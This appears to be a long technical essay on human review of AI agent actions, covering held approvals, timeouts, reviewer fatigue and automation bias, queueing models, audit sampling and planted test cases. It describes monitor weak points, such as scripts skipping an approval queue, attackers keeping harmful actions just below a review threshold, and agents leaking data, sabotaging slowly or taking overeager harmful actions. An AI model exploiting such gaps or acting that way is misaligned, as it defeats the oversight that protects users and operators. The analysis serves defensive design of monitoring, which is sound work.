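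For these reasons, operators usually block only some actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a middle level between running an action without review and holding it for approval, where recoverable actions run and the user gets a notification so that they can undo them. This works only if the user reads the notification within the harm window. The guide puts sending email at this level, which is a doubtful choice because nobody can undo sending an email that contains customer records. Whether an action is recoverable depends on its content as well as its type.

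Review can also happen after the agent acts but before the result is final, which places it between blocking and after-the-fact review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a person inspecting the outcome before the agent commits it or continues. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) automates this step for coding agents. A language model sees the command, the user's task and a report of the command's effects, and the system keeps the new state only if the model allows it. The model can thus judge what a command did as well as what it appeared to do. But a command may set something up to run later, at the next installation or startup, so the model's instructions warn against treating the absence of a visible network effect as proof of safety. This kind of review helps only with effects that the system can contain until the decision.

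### When nobody answers

A held action needs a rule for the case in which no decision comes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that connects models to their tools, compares three rules:

| Rule | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deny after a time limit | work doesn't stall | the system answers for the person |
| Wait without limit | only a person ever answers | work can stall indefinitely |
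| Wait without limit, with one reminder | only a person ever answers | work can still stall, but the person hears about it |

Four of the five systems it tested wait indefinitely. This is fine for a programmer who will see the request after lunch, but less suitable for a company with thousands of agents, where some may sit idle for days before anyone notices.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, takes the opposite position. It recommends denying an action when a request for human approval times out. For actions that the system has deferred until it can resolve them, it requires denial by default and forbids letting them run after a timeout. The two documents agree on the most important point, that silence does not count as approval.

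In the example with three reviewers and a one-hour limit, denial by timeout would affect only about 4% of cases, although 36% wait longer than an hour when there is no limit. About 11 actions a day would be denied without a reviewer's decision, ten of them harmless.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires the system to withdraw all open requests when a user stops the agent, and to tell the model that nobody refused them. It would also be useful to tell the agent when a request has timed out without anyone looking at it. Otherwise, the agent may believe a person rejected its plan and abandon a legitimate task when it could ask again in the morning.

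A reviewer may also approve a request after the agent has given up and done the job another way. In the design of *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a decision that arrives after the deadline has no effect, and a timely approval releases only the exact request that the reviewer saw. *Right to History* (2026) adds a check at the moment of approval, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the hold.

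Neither measure covers changes in the world after approval. A reviewer might approve the deletion of an old backup because a newer one exists, and the newer one might fail ten minutes before the deletion runs. This will happen more often as the queue grows, so a slow blocking review can release actions that were safe only when the reviewer checked them. These designs also need a reviewer to be available. *If Agents Were Angels* states that its model doesn't guarantee a response, and the software released with it can hold an action but can't yet resume it.

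### What the agent does in the meantime

Holding one action doesn't necessarily stop the agent. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent whose action needs approval receives a reference number and can work on other tasks until the decision arrives. This keeps one risky request from stopping the whole session, and it would save many of the 310 hours. But the agent can also keep acting while a person decides whether it is dangerous.

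*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, from August 2026, explains that if an agent continues while a case is pending, the rejection may arrive after other actions have built on the disputed one. If everything stops, one ambiguous case can block unrelated, low-risk work. As design advice rather than a measured result, the monograph recommends that operators decide in advance whether a flag pauses the action, the agent's whole run, the code repository or every agent, and which later actions are off limits until the decision.

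The longer a review takes, the more likely the agent is to take an action that depends on the case before the review ends. If an agent takes one action a minute and each has a 1% chance of depending on the case, the chance of at least one such action during an average turnaround of 75 minutes is $1 - 0.99^{75}$, or 53%. With four reviewers and a turnaround of 20 minutes, it is 18%.

AARM lets independent actions proceed, tracks the order of deferred ones, and denies further actions once too many are pending in a session. The limit keeps too many unresolved cases from building up, but the system still has to recognise which actions are independent. For example, if a monitor holds an agent's attempt to upload customer records, writing a support ticket looks unrelated unless the agent pastes the records into it.

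The hold can also fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a queue for decisions that only a person was supposed to make. An audit found ways around it. When a required component was missing, some scripts carried on without approval. Any action that gets through this way can only be reviewed afterwards, even though the operator's model treats it as blocked. Operators can test for this by switching off parts of the system, rejecting a harmless dummy action, and checking that it never runs.

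How much the operator pauses should depend on what the monitor has flagged. If the concern is one command, such as a deletion that may have the wrong target, holding that command is enough. If the monitor flags signs that the agent may be pursuing a harmful goal, the operator should suspend the whole agent, because it could use any other tool it can reach to cause the same harm.

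## How reliable human reviewers are under load

The running example assumes that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful cases they read, however many they have already read and however long the queue is. Some models assume that the human verdict is always right. Studies of people doing similar work support neither assumption, though they disagree about what makes reviewers less accurate and by how much.

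### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, would become the default in Claude Code. With the announcement, it published a direct test of whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

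| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic gives the two totals and the counts of 800 and 6, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

People also tended to miss what the classifier missed. They caught 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the errors were independent, blocking a command whenever either objected would have stopped 90.5%, but the actual figure is 89.6%, barely more than the classifier achieved alone. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.09, much lower than between most pairs of language models, but it matters a lot if people are meant to catch the classifier's misses. A model using people's average catch rate of 13.6%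 would predict about 16 such catches, but there were only six. With so few, the true catch rate on commands the classifier allowed could be from about 2% to 11%.

In a series, people see only what the monitors flag, so the relevant figure is the 14.6%. Claude Code's auto mode includes a small series of this kind, because it goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent keeps proposing dangerous commands, the decision therefore passes to the user, who is the less reliable judge, although a user who has just seen three blocks is probably paying more attention than the testers were.

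Blocking also fell as sessions got longer, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position. Testers who approved everything quickly may simply have reached their 50th prompt sooner.

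The study is weak evidence of how well a professional review team would do. The testers were users trying to finish a coding task, so approval prompts interrupted them, and they had no codebase of their own to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and it doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a handful, the 1,053 results contain less information about the classifier than they seem to. Replacing the example's 80% with 14.6% would lower the pipeline's recall to 12.5%, which is a reasonable warning about permission prompts but a poor estimate for professional reviewers.

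Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety pipeline flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The company also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.98% of commands if 0.02% were harmful. A stronger sign of fatigue is that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

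### Harmful cases that hardly ever appear

Radiologists are a closer comparison, because reading images is their job and they also miss things. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the regular workload of a Boston-area screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 added cases in one laboratory session, so half the cases they saw there had cancer.

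| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight. The usual explanation, that people raise their threshold for reporting something rare, can't easily account for the whole difference. On the kind of curve used earlier for the second monitor, lowering false positives from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to only about 17%. The rest may come from chance, or from other differences between a clinic and a laboratory.

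*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 publications, comparing searches in which 1% to 30% of images contained a target with searches in which about half did. Observers were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other images did not reliably change. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

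The monitors in the example partly protect reviewers from this effect, since they raise the share of harmful cases from 0.02% to 6.4%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that sorting cases in this way may shift readers' thresholds without their noticing. A change to the monitors can therefore change how reviewers judge cases. For instance, if correlated false alarms halved precision, reviewers would expect to find fewer harmful cases.

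The 80% may also be too high for live work if the operator measured it on a test set in which half the cases were harmful. If misses rose by the same factor as in Evans and colleagues' study, they would go from 20% to 50%, and reviewers would recognise only half of the harmful cases.

The effect could be weaker for AI review, or reversed. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after every image whether they had been right, and a reviewer who approves an agent's action usually doesn't find out whether that was right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted single items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include more borderline items in it. Deciding whether an agent's command is harmful is arguably closer to sorting than to searching an image for a hidden object, so reviewers who rarely see a real attack might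 start to flag unusual but harmless actions.

### Hours of work and speed

The largest test in real work did not find that people miss more the longer they watch for something. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Psychologists have long believed that detection declines with time, an idea that goes back to radar operators in the Second World War, whose detection rates dropped after 30 to 45 minutes.

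| Cases read since the last break of 20 minutes or more | Time per case | Women recalled for more tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 seconds | 4.66% |
| 100 | 60.6 seconds | 3.69% |
| 200 | 55.1 seconds | 3.24% |

Experts got faster and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through a batch, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. Two experts read some batches in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so it wasn't due to easier cases at the end.

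Even so, the study can't exclude a modest decline. It estimates that every five extra cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a plausible range of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, the central estimate implies a fall of roughly 8% in the odds, and the lower end a fall of about a fifth. An earlier Norwegian study, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, found 5% fewer detected cancers after 100 cases. Both declines are much smaller than the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, a 74% drop in the odds.

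The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. In another field study, airport screeners with the same freedom worked for up to an hour and detected as many planted threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes. But a reviewer whose queue keeps growing may not feel free to take breaks.

Working faster seems to harm accuracy more when cases are complicated. *Computed tomographic colonography* explains that radiologists can read simple X-rays quickly with relatively little loss of accuracy, whereas faster reading of scans with many images commonly harms it. A long agent session is more like these scans than a simple X-ray. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. In the example, that would raise the reviewers' miss rate from 20% to 25% and reduce the pipeline's recall to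 64%, a much smaller loss than the rarity effect could cause.

### Deference to the machine's verdict

A reviewer who can see the monitor's conclusion may stop looking for anything else. In a British study, 10 readers with a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*) examined 60 mammograms without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Their median sensitivity on the cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Eye tracking showed slightly shorter and less frequent fixations on those images.

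Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found an even larger effect with a pretend AI system in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Their 27 radiologists assigned the right category to about 80% of mammograms when the system suggested it. When the system suggested a wrong category, inexperienced readers were right 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46%. The system gained the readers' trust by being right on the first 10 cases, then was wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against assuming these percentages hold in practice, because the readers never used a real product.

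Experience sometimes removes automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the software had marked false findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the marks.

Deferring to the tool has different consequences when reviewers see only the cases it flags. If they always followed the flag, they would catch every harmful case that reached them but also block every harmless one. The British readers didn't always follow it. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, they were right more often with it than without it (39% compared with 21%). The larger risk is that a harmful case only just reaches the threshold and the reviewer moves on because its score is low.

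Reviewers may also recognise a problem and still do what the AI suggests. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI risk estimates changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. A team that scores reviewers only on their classifications would miss these errors.

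### Why a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long

None of this requires reviewers to be tired or biased. In *Queue & AI*, the May 2026 model mentioned earlier, reviewers check less in busy periods simply because they weigh the costs correctly. Suppose a draft written by AI contains an error with probability $\pi$, and an error that escapes costs $K$. After $r$ hours of review, a share $e^{-\kappa r}$ of errors remains undetected, where $\kappa$ measures the reviewer's skill. An hour of review costs $\theta$, because other work has to wait. The reviewer chooses $r$ to minimise

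$$\theta r + K\pi e^{-\kappa r}.$$

Extra review is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, that is, while $\kappa K \pi e^{-\kappa r} > \theta$. Setting the two sides equal gives

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}, \qquad r^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi^*} \quad \text{for } \pi > \pi^*.$$

The reviewer passes every draft with a risk below $\pi^*$ without reading it. Substituting $r^*$ back in shows that the reviewer checks each of the other drafts only until its remaining risk falls to the same threshold, $\pi^*$.

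The congestion penalty $\theta$ from the section on thresholds depends on how busy the queue is. The model's worked example compares an ordinary period with one in which risky drafts are more common. Both periods have the same number of arrivals, but risky drafts take longer to review.

| | Ordinary mix | More risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 50% | 62% |
| Cost of an hour's review, $\theta$ | 0.43 | 1.32 |
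| Risk at which review starts, $\pi^*$ | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Review time for a draft with a 50% risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Chance of catching its error, if it has one | 79% | 34% |

The last two rows follow from the formulas. The same draft gets less than a third of the attention it did before because the other items in the queue have become more dangerous, even though utilisation is still only 62%.

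The model is theoretical, and its numbers don't come from any workplace. It also assumes that errors fall at random. An attacker who learned the threshold could keep every harmful action just below it, so the paper suggests making some checks unpredictable. The larger doubt for AI monitoring is about $K$. Reviewers feel the length of the queue every day, while a missed attack may harm somebody else, perhaps months later. In that case, reviewers would check even less than is optimal in the model.

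### Load-dependent accuracy in the running example

If reviewers' recognition rate falls from 80% to 50%, the pipeline's recall falls from 68.4% to $0.855 \times 0.5$, or about 43%. Reviewers would catch 8.6 harmful outputs a day instead of 13.7, even if the monitors performed the same.

The example can use the curve from *Queue & AI* to connect recognition with load. If reviewers find 80% of harmful cases with 15 minutes of review, they find a fraction $1 - 0.2^{t/15}$ with $t$ minutes. The table combines this curve with the earlier calculation of timely recall, in which harm windows average two hours.

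| Minutes per case | Harmful cases recognised | Recall | Timely recall, three reviewers | Timely recall, four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 68% | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 66% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 6.5 | 50% | 43% | 40% | 41% |

With three reviewers, cutting each review to 10 minutes prevents more harm, because the shorter queue more than makes up for the extra mistakes. With four, the queue is already short, so faster reviews only cause reviewers to miss more. A manager who measures accuracy alone would forbid the faster reviews in both teams. These results depend on the assumed relationship between review time and accuracy, which wouldn't apply to a reviewer who can't understand a session at all in 10 minutes.

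Hurrying is a worse response to a real overload. The next table covers the earlier overload, in which correlated false alarms send three reviewers 517 cases a day. It ignores waiting times and assumes that unread cases go ahead and that false alarms have doubled at every score.

| What reviewers do | Cases read per day | Harmful cases recognised per day | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, 8.4 minutes each | 517 | 10.1 | 51% |
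| Read in arrival order until time runs out, 15 minutes each | 288 | 7.6 | 38% |
| Read the highest scores first, 15 minutes each | 288 | 12.8 | 64% |

If the choice is left to them, conscientious reviewers may well choose the first row, because leaving cases unread feels wrong. Carefully reviewing only the top-scoring half works much better if the scores can still be used to rank cases during the surge.

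### When mistakes add to the backlog

A harmful case that a reviewer misses can become an incident, which the same reviewers often have to investigate. In the example, three reviewers have about 5.2 spare hours a day. If each miss leads to an hour of investigation, they have time for 5.2 misses a day out of the 17.1 harmful cases they receive. If they recognise less than about 69% of those cases, work arrives faster than they can finish it. If the longer backlog then makes them less accurate, accuracy and backlog both keep getting worse. Four reviewers would have 29 spare hours a day, enough to keep up even if they recognised none of the harmful cases.

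This loop depends on reviewers becoming less accurate without getting faster, as tired people might. If they become less accurate because they hurry, the time they save helps reduce the backlog. Cutting reviews from 15 minutes to 6.5 frees about 38 hours a day and causes 5.1 more misses. The backlog therefore shrinks unless each miss takes more than about 7.4 hours to clean up. Dealing with a leak of customer records could easily take longer than that, but restoring an overwritten test file would not. The operator needs to know both review times and the follow-up work per missed case to tell whether the backlog will grow or shrink.

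### Which remedies are worth their cost

Compulsory breaks have the weakest support of the ways to limit load. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose the length of their sessions, since false alarms rose again after every break. A limit on daily cases has some indirect support: the review of errors in cancer imaging cites research finding significantly more errors among radiologists who read over 20 body scans a day. Adding a fourth reviewer around the clock costs four more salaries, but the shorter queue would make it worth considering even if accuracy stayed the same.

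Planting known harmful cases among the real ones makes harm seem less rare to reviewers. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target to every 250 real ones improved detection of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting data leaks may therefore do little to help reviewers detect slow sabotage. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies for missed rare targets, of which only bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases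 did no better than a second reader.

Planting one case for every five real ones, as with the students, would give the example's reviewers 53 extra cases a day. Three reviewers could not handle the total load, and with four the mean wait would rise from 5 minutes to about 15. Planting fewer cases might still be worthwhile because planted cases also measure how much reviewers miss.

Second readers cost the most. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening* describes English breast screening, where two specialists read every case and further readers settle disagreements. Becker and colleagues report mixed laboratory results on whether a second reader helps with rare targets. In the example, suppose the second reviewer reads whatever the first has cleared, and the two share a verdict 30% of the time and otherwise err independently.

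| Second reading of | Extra hours per day | Extra catches per day | Hours per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cleared cases | 63 | 1.9 | 33 |
| Cleared cases among the 64 highest scores | 13 | 1.5 | 9 |

Most operators would do better with the second row. It leaves out harmless actions that a second reader would wrongly block, and it still requires a fourth reviewer.

Hiding the monitor's score takes almost no staff time, but it deprives reviewers of useful information. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately when they could see the AI's assessment. Suppose a low score in the example cuts recognition by the same proportion as in the British study, from 80% to 44%, for the 3.3 harmful cases a day outside the top priority class. Reviewers who saw the scores would then catch 1.2 fewer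 of these cases a day. Showing scores would make up for that loss if it raised recognition of the other 13.8 harmful cases from 80% to about 89%.

The operator could ask reviewers for a first verdict before showing them the score. Reviewers would still get the score, and the operator would have a record of their independent judgment. This takes a little more care when the queue puts the highest scores first, because reviewers who know the order can guess that a case they open when the queue is nearly empty scored low.

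## How to estimate the inputs when most cases are never checked

The recall figures in the example so far come from a table of made-up inputs. A real operator has to measure recall. The pipeline's own records are of little help because people label only the cases that the monitors escalate, which statisticians call selective labelling.

### What the records leave out

In the example, reviewers label 267 of each day's 100,000 outputs and confirm 13.7 of them as harmful, which gives an estimated precision of 5.1%. This is close to the true precision of 6.4%, but lower because reviewers miss a fifth of the harmful outputs they read.

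The labelled cases overstate recall. Both monitors flagged every output that people confirmed as harmful, so these cases alone would put the monitors' recall at 100% instead of 85.5%. Complaints and incidents reveal a few misses, but usually too few to correct the estimate. If one in ten of the 6.3 daily misses came to light, the whole pipeline's recall would appear to be 96%, when it is really 68.4%.

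The records can also hide a failing monitor. If stage 1's recall dropped from 95% to 50%, the pipeline's true recall would fall to 36%, while the recall calculated from the records would still be 85%. People would confirm 7.2 harmful outputs a day instead of 13.7, and the operator might conclude that harm had become rarer.

Test sets built from real incidents have a milder form of this problem. Anthropic collected its 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may well miss those at a higher rate than the 17% measured here. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same set, which tends to make the result look better. Its later comparison of manual approval with auto mode drew only on accounts that had agreed to the use of their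 data, and used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, so it leaves out harmful sessions that the pipeline missed.

### Auditing at random

A random audit covers the unchecked cases by having people read outputs drawn at random, whatever their score. It is unbiased but very slow when harm is rare. In the example, 94,982 outputs a day pass stage 1 unflagged, and on average one of them is harmful. An audit of 1,000 of these has a $1{,}000/94{,}982$, or about 1%, chance of including it. Reading those 1,000 outputs takes 250 hours, nearly four times as long as reading all the escalated cases. A daily audit of this size would include a missed case about once every 95 days.

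Most audits will find nothing, but a clean audit still limits how common misses can be. If a share $p$ of the pool is harmful, $n$ random cases are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit,

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the harmful share could still be as high as 0.3%, or 285 outputs a day, after 1,000 clean cases. Stage 1's recall could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 100%, even if the operator knew that it flags 19 harmful outputs a day.

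To plan an audit, the operator can work backwards from a recall target. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on natural-language database queries, shows that if a system has found at least $G$ true cases, its recall is at least $t$ only if it has missed no more than $G(1-t)/t$. For a target of 90% at stage 1, that is $19 \times 0.1/0.9 = 2.1$ misses a day. By the rule of three, establishing this would require about 135,000 clean cases, which would take one person about 17 years to check. The audit would probably not come out clean, because a sample of that size from a pool with one miss a day would produce at least one find about 76% of the time.

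Misses are much easier to find among the cases the second monitor discards than among the outputs that stage 1 let through. The second monitor discards 4,751 cases a day, of which 1.9 are harmful, so one in 2,500 is a miss, compared with one in 95,000 at stage 1. This small pool contains about two thirds of the monitors' misses.

### How many audits are enough

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate audit sizes for a related purpose. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain them. A piece of work fails if nobody there understands it well enough. The number of audits needed to find at least one failure with probability $d$ is

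$$n = \frac{\ln(1-d)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the failure rate, rounded up to a whole number. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the last two apply the formula to the example.

| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 in 2,500 (stage 2's discards) | 1,700 | 5,800 | 11,500 |
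| 1 in 95,000 (passed by stage 1) | 65,800 | 218,700 | 437,400 |

Seventeen audits every three months can reveal that a quarter of a company's work is poorly understood, but small audits are nearly useless for detecting rare harm. Bodkin and colleagues say that auditors need to rely on signs of risk when failures are less common. Finding one failure shows only that failures exist, and estimating how common they are requires finding many more.

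The table assumes that the auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of a company's teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. If the auditors drew all 22 audits from two randomly chosen teams, their chance of finding a failure would be 19%, not 90%. An AI operator who audits many outputs from a few sessions has the same problem.

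Auditors can also bias a random sample by dropping awkward cases. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors cancel an audit chosen by judgement if the evidence is reassuring, but not one drawn at random. If the audit meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as though it had failed. In a monitoring pipeline, an agent session that reviewers can't reconstruct should similarly stay in the sample, because confusing sessions may be the ones that monitors miss.

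Recall estimated from samples is biased because it is a ratio of estimates, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes in the context of document searches. If the example's operator audited 1,000 unflagged outputs a day and calculated stage 1's recall each time, the result would be 100% on 99 days out of 100 and 17% on the other. The daily figures would average 99.1%, although the true recall is 95%. Adding up the counts over many days before calculating recall removes most of this bias.

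### Reading suspicious cases more often

An audit can find more misses if it draws high-scoring cases more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, each case has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the audit draws case $i$ with probability $q_i$, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat M = \sum_{i \text{ found harmful}} \frac{1}{q_i}.$$

A harmful case that had a one-in-30 chance of selection stands for 30 misses.

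Suppose stage 1's scores follow the curve used earlier to set thresholds. Of the outputs it doesn't flag, about 15,000 a day score just below the threshold, and these include 86% of the harmful outputs it misses. The other 80,000 include the remaining 14%. The next table compares three ways of sampling 1,000 outputs a day for 100 days, during which stage 1 misses 100 harmful outputs.

| Daily sample | Weight of a find near the threshold | Weight of a find far below | Average number of finds | Standard error of the estimate |
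|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 95 | 95 | 1.1 | 97 |
| 500 near the threshold, 500 far below | 30 | 160 | 2.9 | 69 |
| 900 near the threshold, 100 far below | 17 | 800 | 5.1 | 113 |

The last design finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate. In most 100-day periods it finds about five misses near the threshold and none far below it, so the operator estimates about 85. But it has a 2% chance of finding one far below, which adds 800 to the estimate. Weights make an estimate unstable when a few rarely sampled cases can dominate the total.

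The even split is close to the best possible. The sampling rate should be proportional to the square root of the harmful share. The upper band's harmful share is about 32 times the lower band's, so its outputs should be about 5.6 times as likely to be sampled. Even with this design, 25,000 hours of reading gives an estimate with a standard error of 69 misses when the true total is 100.

The operator must choose sampling rates without knowing where the harm is. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the ideal design would concentrate on the defective cases, but this requires knowing their labels in advance. It therefore divides cases into bands and applies weights within each band, which protects against uncalibrated scores. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends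 random samples within bands for platforms that have to report recall. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias it, provided the human labels are right.

Rarity remains the main obstacle. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses weighted sampling to test classifiers on rare categories. It reports that the alternatives based on active learning and bands either need hundreds to thousands of labels to start or assume budgets in the thousands. Whatever the method, every case needs some minimum chance of selection. This minimum caps the weights, and an output that can't be selected, such as one from an unmonitored system, can't contribute to the estimate.

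### Planting cases with known answers

Operators can avoid the long search for rare harm by writing harmful cases, feeding them in at the start of the pipeline, and counting how many it catches. In the example, an operator who planted ten a day would have 1,000 known harmful cases after 100 days and would estimate the pipeline's recall at 68.4%, give or take three percentage points. About 855 of these cases would reach people and take 214 hours to review, less than 1% of the time the audits above would take.

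With three busy reviewers, even these few extra cases would raise the mean wait from 60 minutes to about 107. Operators who only want to test the monitors can withdraw the planted cases before reviewers see them, but then they learn nothing about the reviewers.

The greater weakness is that the result applies only to the kinds of harm someone thought to plant. Suppose 90% of real harm is data leaks, of which the monitors catch 95%, and 10% is slow sabotage, of which they catch 20%. Planting only leaks gives an estimated recall of 95%, while true recall is 87.5%. If sabotage grew to half of all harm, true recall would fall to 57.5%, but the estimate would stay at 95%.

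The Claude Code classifier's miss rate, for example, was about three times as high on real overeager actions as on synthetic attempts to leak data. This gap shows that a good score on one kind of harm is a poor guide to performance on another. It doesn't show that synthetic cases are easier, because the two sets contain different harms. Random audits can turn up harms that nobody anticipated, so a sensible operator would use them alongside planted cases and plant more cases based on each new kind of miss.

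### Labels that arrive late and go out of date

Banks have a similar problem with fraud. They may learn whether a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation or a dispute, and by then fraudsters may have changed their methods. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) requires the available evidence to justify each kind of automatic decision.

A fixed model scores each payment. The system approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to people. The bank sets a limit $\alpha$ on the share of errors in each automatic group: fraud among approved payments and legitimate customers among blocked ones. It also audits payments at random, at a fixed rate. In each period the framework takes the audits whose labels have arrived and checks every candidate threshold. It certifies a threshold if

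$$U + L \times \text{mean age of the labels} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

$U$ is a statistical upper limit on the error rate, calculated from the audits. When the audits find no errors, it reduces to the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. $L$ is the most the bank believes the error rate could rise per period. The framework automates as many cases as the certified thresholds allow. If it can't certify any threshold for approval or for blocking, it sends the affected cases to people.

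The bank has to choose $L$ in advance and can't estimate it from the data. Deng proves that past labels can't guarantee anything about current cases without some assumption about change over time. The same past records are consistent with every payment approved today being fraudulent and with none being fraudulent. Pooling more periods gives a tighter $U$ but relies on older labels, so the best window has to balance the two.

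The margin below the permitted error rate can be small. In one of Deng's test records, there are 85 errors in 6,643 audits, a rate of 1.28%, and the labels are 15 days old on average. The upper limit on the error rate is 1.906%, and the permitted rate is 2%. With $L = 0$, which makes no allowance for the error rate rising over time, the framework approves 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. This threshold would have failed if the bank had allowed for a rise of just 0.007 percentage points a day.

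The framework counts audits toward the same budget as other reviews. On that day, people had to decide 490 payments and audit 308 of those approved automatically, for a total of 798. Auditing a payment that people were already going to review adds no work. More auditing can therefore reduce or increase the total work. With labels three days late, auditing 5% of the same online payments meant that people reviewed 27.0% of all cases. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

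Deng tested the framework on three public datasets, with simulated audits and delays. The last three columns show the share of cases automated when $L$ is a given percentage of the permitted error rate per period.

| Dataset | Cases needing human review, $L = 0$ | Automated, $L = 0$ | Automated, $L = 1\%$ | Automated, $L = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 24.1% | 84.4% | 53.0% | 0% |
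| Card payments | 46.0% | 67.4% | 40.5% | 0% |
| Blockchain transactions | 43.1% | 81.3% | 73.8% | 0% |

The first two figures in each row add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases. A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and a longer step for the blockchain data, so the rows aren't directly comparable. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, Deng expected the framework to stop automating at $L = 10\%$, but it still automated 99.2% of cases.

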